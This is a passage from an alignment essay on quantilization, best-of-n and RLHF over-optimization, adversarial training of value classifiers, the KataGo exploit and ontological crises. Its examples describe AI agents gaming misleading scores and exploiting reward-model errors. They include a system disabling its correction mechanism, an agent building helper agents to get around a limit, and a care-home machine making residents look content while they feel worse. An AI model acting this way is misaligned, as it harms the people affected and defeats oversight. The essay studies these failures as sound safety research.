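The average score rises slowly as $q$ falls, while the possible damage rises in proportion to $1/q$. Going from the top hundredth to the top millionth less than doubles the average score but makes the worst-case damage 10,000 times as large. A quantilizer is also poorly suited to tasks people could hardly ever do themselves. If one human in a billion would come up with the right plan, $q$ has to be around one in a billion for the agent to choose it regularly, and a $q$ that small makes the cap on damage worthless.

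*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose half of the trusted actions bring a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000, so that they cancel out. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ chooses only harmful actions and loses 1,000. This can happen because the cap limits how much more common harmful actions can become but still allows beneficial ones to disappear. When hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

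Carey's *When to use quantilization* explains why maximizing a weighted sum of an action's score and its frequency among the demonstrations offers no such protection. The agent will generally settle on a single best action and take it every time. If that action originally had a probability of one in a million, it has become a million times as likely, and it could cause all the hidden harm. Adding an image prior has a similar effect, since it changes which picture is chosen but the optimization still returns only one.

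Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a misleading score. In one, a car has to get out of a valley, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot should hop forwards, but the score rewards leaning. In the third, a pinball game, a player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, agents trained to maximize the score got high scores but played badly, and quantilizers played better. Compared with plain imitation, quantilization did clearly better only for the hopping robot, using the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations, and did somewhat worse in the other two games. Of the three games, the theory gives a guarantee only for pinball.

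Two weaknesses are harder to test in small games. First, a quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution, and humans sometimes do terrible things. A person asked to solve a hard problem might try to build a powerful maximizer. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer will avoid this if doing so would be bizarre under the distribution, which is less reassuring now that large companies are trying to build superhuman AI. Second, MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

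### Present systems

A language model that writes one answer without comparing it to others is sampling, like Grace's face generator. Best-of-$n$ is close to quantilization. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ samples, so its probability rises by a factor of at most $n$, the same cap as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. Guided sampling at $s = 1$ also has a cap. If the classifier accepts 1% of what the generator produces, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely.

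Such caps limit disasters, but answers can still get worse below them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the decline in best-of-$n$ to reward models that are accurate only on typical answers. As $n$ grows, the selected answers become less typical, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Earlier work tried to keep the selected answers close to the model's usual ones. This paper instead lowers the reward of answers the system is uncertain about, in the spirit of Smith and Winkler's remedy. The researchers trained the measure of uncertainty only on grade-school mathematics problems and also tested it on harder mathematics and general reasoning. Turner's worry applies here too, because the measure of uncertainty is a second learned function whose errors a strong enough search could exploit.

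Reinforcement learning against a reward model comes closer to maximization. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, points out that reward models often learn from answers written by older or different language models, so the model in training may be producing unfamiliar answers from the start. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the weight of the usual KL penalty, the best possible result is

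$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is still a distribution over many answers, so Carey's objection to agents that settle on one action doesn't apply directly. But there is no fixed cap on how much a higher reward can favor an answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward 1 point higher than another answer's multiplies an answer's odds relative to the other by about 22,000, and a 2-point lead multiplies them by nearly 500 million.

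The same KL divergence can therefore carry very different risks. If the original model gives a harmful kind of answer once in a million times and the divergence is 10, a quantilizer has $q = e^{-10}$ and gives the harmful answer at most 2.2% of the time. Best-of-$n$ reaches the same divergence at about $n = 60{,}000$, which limits the harmful answer to 6%. A model constrained only by the divergence could give it about 76% of the time.

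*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) changes the estimated values instead of penalizing distance alone. It lowers the values of answers that the data don't support and looks for the best answer among the rest. In its experiments, this avoided over-optimization better than the methods it was compared with. The method still maximizes reward among the supported answers, which can become as common as their reward scores dictate.

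None of this makes a trained language model a grader-optimizer in Turner's sense. The reward shapes the model during training, and afterwards the model writes its answers without using the reward model and not necessarily aiming for a high reward. But training is itself a search, and over-optimization shows that it can find a reward model's errors even if the language model never searches for them. If training rewards whatever looks like hard work, it may produce Turner's boy who values a high evaluation instead of the one who values hard work.

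Developers also combine these methods, such as by running best-of-$n$ on a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The cap of $n$ then applies relative to the trained model, which may already be far from anything people had reason to trust. The cap also compounds over long tasks. An agent that picks the better of two options at each of 100 steps can make a particular course of action up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as likely, even though each choice is mild. To keep the cap at 2, the agent would have to carry out the whole task twice, in a simulation or another setting where mistakes do no harm, and then choose between the two results.

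## Whether values could be made robust as image classes were

Limiting how hard an agent searches would matter less if its learned values had no strange high-scoring cases to find. Adversarial training removed some such cases from image classifiers, so it might do the same for a learned concept of a good outcome. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, disagreed in 2018 about whether it could.

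### Squiggles in the learned boundary

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns. He meant inputs that look typical of the training data but get an answer nobody intended, as adversarial examples do. He thought a capable AI system would run into them because it optimizes, and any plan that achieves an ambitious goal is unusual compared with a random plan. He didn't think any feasible amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. He still supported trying to remove them, and said he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow a billion dollars for the work if Goodfellow could use the money.

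Christiano's best guess was that a network must be larger and have more data to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. He also rejected the assumption that developers would train a system on normal inputs and then expose it to strange ones. They could keep training it on the strange inputs as it produced them, which would keep its average error low even as the inputs changed.

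A low average error isn't enough if a single mistake can be catastrophic, for example if the system disables whatever was supposed to correct it. For this case, Christiano proposed an AI overseer that repeatedly searches for inputs on which the system would behave catastrophically. The overseer only has to be reliable on average. If it fails in 10% of its searches, the developers waste 10% of their tests, which is much less serious than the system failing on 10% of its inputs. At that rate, three independent searches would all miss a flaw only one time in a thousand.

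But the searches may not be independent. A critic objected that an overseer could do well on average and still have a blind spot for the one system that matters. Christiano replied that the overseer would be working on that system repeatedly, so a lasting blind spot would make its average performance poor. This answer works only if someone can tell that a search has missed something. Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI systems grew, without much new effort each time. He believed Yudkowsky put the chance below one in ten.

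Later results on images favour Christiano for small changes to real photographs, but are closer to what Yudkowsky expected for the rest of the input space. As Christiano expected, larger networks and more data raised robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues projected a limit close to what people scored on the same attacked pictures, though they estimated that reaching it would take an enormous amount of computing power. But most of the robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied still accepted static far from any photograph.

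Zack Davis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2024 that the image results support the more optimistic view. He relied on the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that predict the label. If so, the classifier has learned real patterns that people didn't want it to use, rather than an arbitrary boundary, and adversarial training can teach it to ignore them.

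One reply to Davis proposed comparing a network with a reference network trained on the same pictures. Both should have learned the real patterns in the data. If a change to a picture fools the first network but doesn't affect the reference or a person, it probably exploits a quirk of the first network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, had already constructed adversarial examples of this kind, so Davis's account can't cover every case.

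A value classifier could learn misleading patterns from its training data and also have quirks peculiar to a single network. Descriptions of good outcomes tend to use cheerful words, so a network might learn to treat cheerful wording as evidence that an outcome is good. Developers who suspect this can add cheerful descriptions of terrible outcomes to the training data. Nobody can write such examples in advance for a single network's quirks, so training can correct those only if a search finds them.

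### Which changes should make no difference

Adversarial training needs a set of allowed changes and a correct label for every changed input. For photographs, researchers get both almost for free. They allow changes of up to eight brightness steps, and a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog afterwards. In effect, training pushes the classifier $V$ towards

$$V(x') = V(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad d(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

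where $d$ is the distance between two inputs.

A suitable distance is much harder to find for outcomes than for images. Suppose a list of 1,000 facts describes each outcome, and the distance between two outcomes is the number of facts that differ. Two outcomes in which a surgeon operates on a patient might differ only in whether the patient agreed to the operation. They are one fact apart, so even a budget of one fact would train the classifier to ignore consent, and a budget of zero is just ordinary training. Repainting every house in a town, however, could change hundreds of facts without making the outcome any better or worse.

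One could weight each fact by how much it matters, but then the distance would already contain much of the concept that training was supposed to teach. A second network could learn the distance from examples, but a search could exploit its errors too.

Developers can still train on changes that people are confident shouldn't affect a score, such as rewording a description, swapping the names of two strangers or listing the same facts in a different order. This would remove some real errors, but a search for the best outcome isn't limited to those changes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that image classifiers seem to face trade-offs between resisting different kinds of change, such as altering pixels and rotating the picture. When it appeared, nobody had an effective defence against unrestricted changes,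 except in toy problems.

The essay also discusses Go, a board game whose rules define every legal move and determine who has won, so a program that practises against itself never gets a wrong label. KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, learned largely this way. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to exploit it, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The same strategy worked against two other strong programs. Looking further ahead made KataGo harder to exploit but didn't remove the weakness, even when it searched far more than it needed to beat people.

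A precise task and perfect labels therefore don't guarantee robustness. Training also has to include opponents that search for the system's weaknesses. KataGo trained mostly against itself, and self-play did little to reward that kind of search.

### Who decides whether a changed outcome is good

If no distance is reliable, developers can drop the rule that a changed input keeps its label. They would search without a distance limit for outcomes that the classifier scores highly, ask people whether each one is good, and train on the answers. Nearby outcomes could then have different labels, so the example of the patient who refused surgery would no longer be a problem.

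Having people judge every attacked plan would take a lot of time. A hundred passes through the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 produce five million attacked pictures, none of which needs a new human label. Judging five million plans at one minute each would take about 83,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work for one person, and most plans would take longer than a minute.

Errors in the labels are a more serious problem, but only some kinds remain harmful as more labels are collected. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. Of every 21 labels for a picture of a 7, about three will be "7" and each other digit will appear about twice, so the right answer is still the most common. Human mistakes about values are often not random. Suppose 101 people judge an outcome, and each has an independent 40% chance of being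 wrong. The majority is right about 98% of the time. If a misleading description raises everyone's chance of error to 60%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and asking more people lowers that chance further.

A search would also tend to find misleading descriptions. The judges would see the outcomes that score highest on a classifier trained on earlier judgments, so whatever misled people before is likely to reappear in a stronger form. Gaziv and colleagues could change most people's quick answers about a photograph, and careful reasoning may be similarly vulnerable to arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

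Judges could use other AI systems to examine each outcome and point out what is wrong with it. FAR.AI researchers warn in their essay that these helpers would be exploitable too. They rate the risk as high when a system trains on a learned reward, because the training rewards anything that fools the reward model. They also rate it as high when AI systems help people evaluate answers, for instance by debating each other. For systems that only imitate human demonstrations, they rate the risk as low to medium, but they expect such systems to reach roughly human ability at most. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements.

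Correcting one failure may also just lead to a different one. In another version of Arbital's cauldron example, the designers respond to the flood by forbidding the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent then uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which flood the workshop instead. A judge who labelled the first flood "bad" would not have taught the agent to avoid building these helpers.

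Christiano wanted a system that never does anything irreversibly destructive, which is an easier goal than getting every label right. Such a system can leave a wide margin for error by rejecting any plan that comes near a possible catastrophe, even if that rules out many harmless plans. It wouldn't have to learn whether a town is better with blue houses, and judges would only have to recognize disasters. This makes both requirements much easier to meet, but a critic in the 2018 exchange doubted that the goal could stay separate from the rest of the task. If a system's job is to help prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of nearly every judgment it makes, and one consistent error could affect many small decisions at once.

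Whatever the goal, it would be hard to know whether the training had worked. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences that other researchers had recently published at leading conferences. The developers had tried to test each defence with attacks designed to defeat it, but their tests were incomplete. Anyone who doubts a defence for an image classifier can attack it and look at the results, but a critic of a value classifier would also need a way to establish that the outcome found by the attack is actually bad.

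### When the agent's model of the world becomes finer

So far the outcomes have had fixed descriptions. An agent that keeps learning may come to describe the world in different terms, and its values may then have no clear meaning. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of breakdown an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

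Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's raw observations, which keep the same form whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the room and not about the thermometer reading, which the agent might find easier to manipulate. He instead translates the old goal into the new model. Let $U_0(t)$ be the score of state $t$ in the old model, and let $\phi(t \mid s)$ be the probability that state $s$ in the new model corresponds to it. The new score is the average

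$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_0(t)$$

A computer chooses $\phi$ by searching for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other as accurately as possible. The predictions cover what the agent will observe and how each action will change the state.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the translation matched each new end with the same old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle place, which has no counterpart in the old model, was matched about half to the old second place and half to the old third. The translated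 goal gave the right end a score of 1 and every other place 0, as desired.

If the goal had been to stand in the second place, the new middle place would have scored about 0.5, although nobody had decided what it was worth. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also reached different solutions from different starting points, so an agent's values could depend on which translation the search happened to find.

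A slightly larger example shows what can happen when a finer model also reveals new things to do. Suppose a machine runs a care home and measures how content the residents are with a single number from 0 to 10, which is also its score. Each point takes one unit of effort and the machine has six units, so its highest possible score is 6.

Its new model divides contentment into the residents' facial expressions $e$, what they report $r$, and how they feel $f$. In every case it has seen, the three were equal. Any weighted average of them therefore agrees with the old score on all past data:

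$$U_1 = w_e e + w_r r + w_f f, \qquad w_e + w_r + w_f = 1$$

The machine also learns that it can change the three separately. A point of expression costs 0.2 units of effort, a point of reported contentment costs 0.2, and a point of feeling costs 0.6. Raising all three together still costs one unit per point. If everything starts at zero, these are the best results for different weights:

| What the score counts | Expression | Report | Feeling | Score |
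|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, one number | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All three equally | 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| Expression only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Feeling only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best score can't be lower than before. If $A_0$ is the set of options the old model could describe, $A_1$ is the larger set, and the two scores agree on the old options, then

$$\max_{a \in A_1} U_1(a) \ge \max_{a \in A_0} U_0(a)$$

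because the machine can still choose whatever was best before. With equal weights the score rises from 6 to 7.8, while the residents' feelings fall from 6 to 3.3. The old model couldn't have represented this outcome, since it had only one number for all three quantities. Nobody who tested the machine under the old model could have asked it about smiling residents who feel miserable. Arbital uses the term "context change" for this general problem, in which an agent that seemed to behave well gains new options and turns to extreme ones.

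De Blanc's translation caps the new scores at the top of the old scale, because each new score is an average of old ones. In the care home, however, that cap is 10, and the machine had never been able to reach more than 6. If its only sensors are cameras and microphones, unhappy residents whose expressions and reports score 10 will look and sound perfectly content. The translation would then probably match them with the old state "contentment 10", unless their unhappiness later showed up in something the sensors record.

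### What a better model could repair

In the last row of the table, the finer model helps. If people care about how the residents feel, a machine that counts only feelings raises the result from 6 to 10. An odd-looking optimum can therefore be better than the ordinary outcome it replaces, though an observer might take this one for a failure because the residents have blank faces and report nothing good.

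A finer model also makes it possible to learn the right weights. Suppose the training data includes a resident with an expression of 10, a report of 10 and a feeling of 0, and judges correctly score this case 0. If no weight can be negative, this example forces $w_e$ and $w_r$ to zero and leaves all the weight on feeling. Under the old model the example was useless, because there was no single level of contentment to record. But if the judges see only the expression and the report, and score the same case 10, the example forces the weight on feeling to zero, so the finer model also learns faster from the judges' errors.

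An agent may also keep its old concepts when it learns finer ones. Chemistry follows in principle from particle physics, but nobody can do much chemistry by calculating with particles. Similarly, an agent that understands quantum mechanics would still need concepts such as "room" and "person" to plan in a reasonable time. If its values refer to people, they may need little translation when its understanding of physics changes. The care home's problem would remain, because it arose from new ways of acting on the residents, not from losing the concept of a resident.

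Capable models already know a good deal about what people value. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people can in ordinary cases. A model like that could notice that smiling but miserable residents are unlike anything in its training data, and could probably say why people would object. But noticing this protects the residents only if the agent's values give it a reason to act. The same difficulty came up with Turner's diamond seeker and the cheap crystal.

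An experiment could help decide which effect is stronger. Researchers would train a series of increasingly capable models as value classifiers, all on the same human judgments. They would then search for the outcomes each classifier scores highest and show them to people who know everything the outcomes involve, including how the residents really feel. If people accepted more of these outcomes as the models improved, and continued to accept them as the search became stronger, that would suggest that better models learn the intended concept and not just its correlates. If the classifiers instead became more accurate on ordinary cases while their top outcomes stayed bad, or moved to situations that the weaker models couldn't describe, Yudkowsky's expectation would look more likely.

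The reward model experiments by Gao and colleagues are the closest to such a test so far. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization, which is mild evidence for the optimistic result. But the answers were scored by a still larger reward model, whose only input was the text of each answer, as it was for the models being tested.
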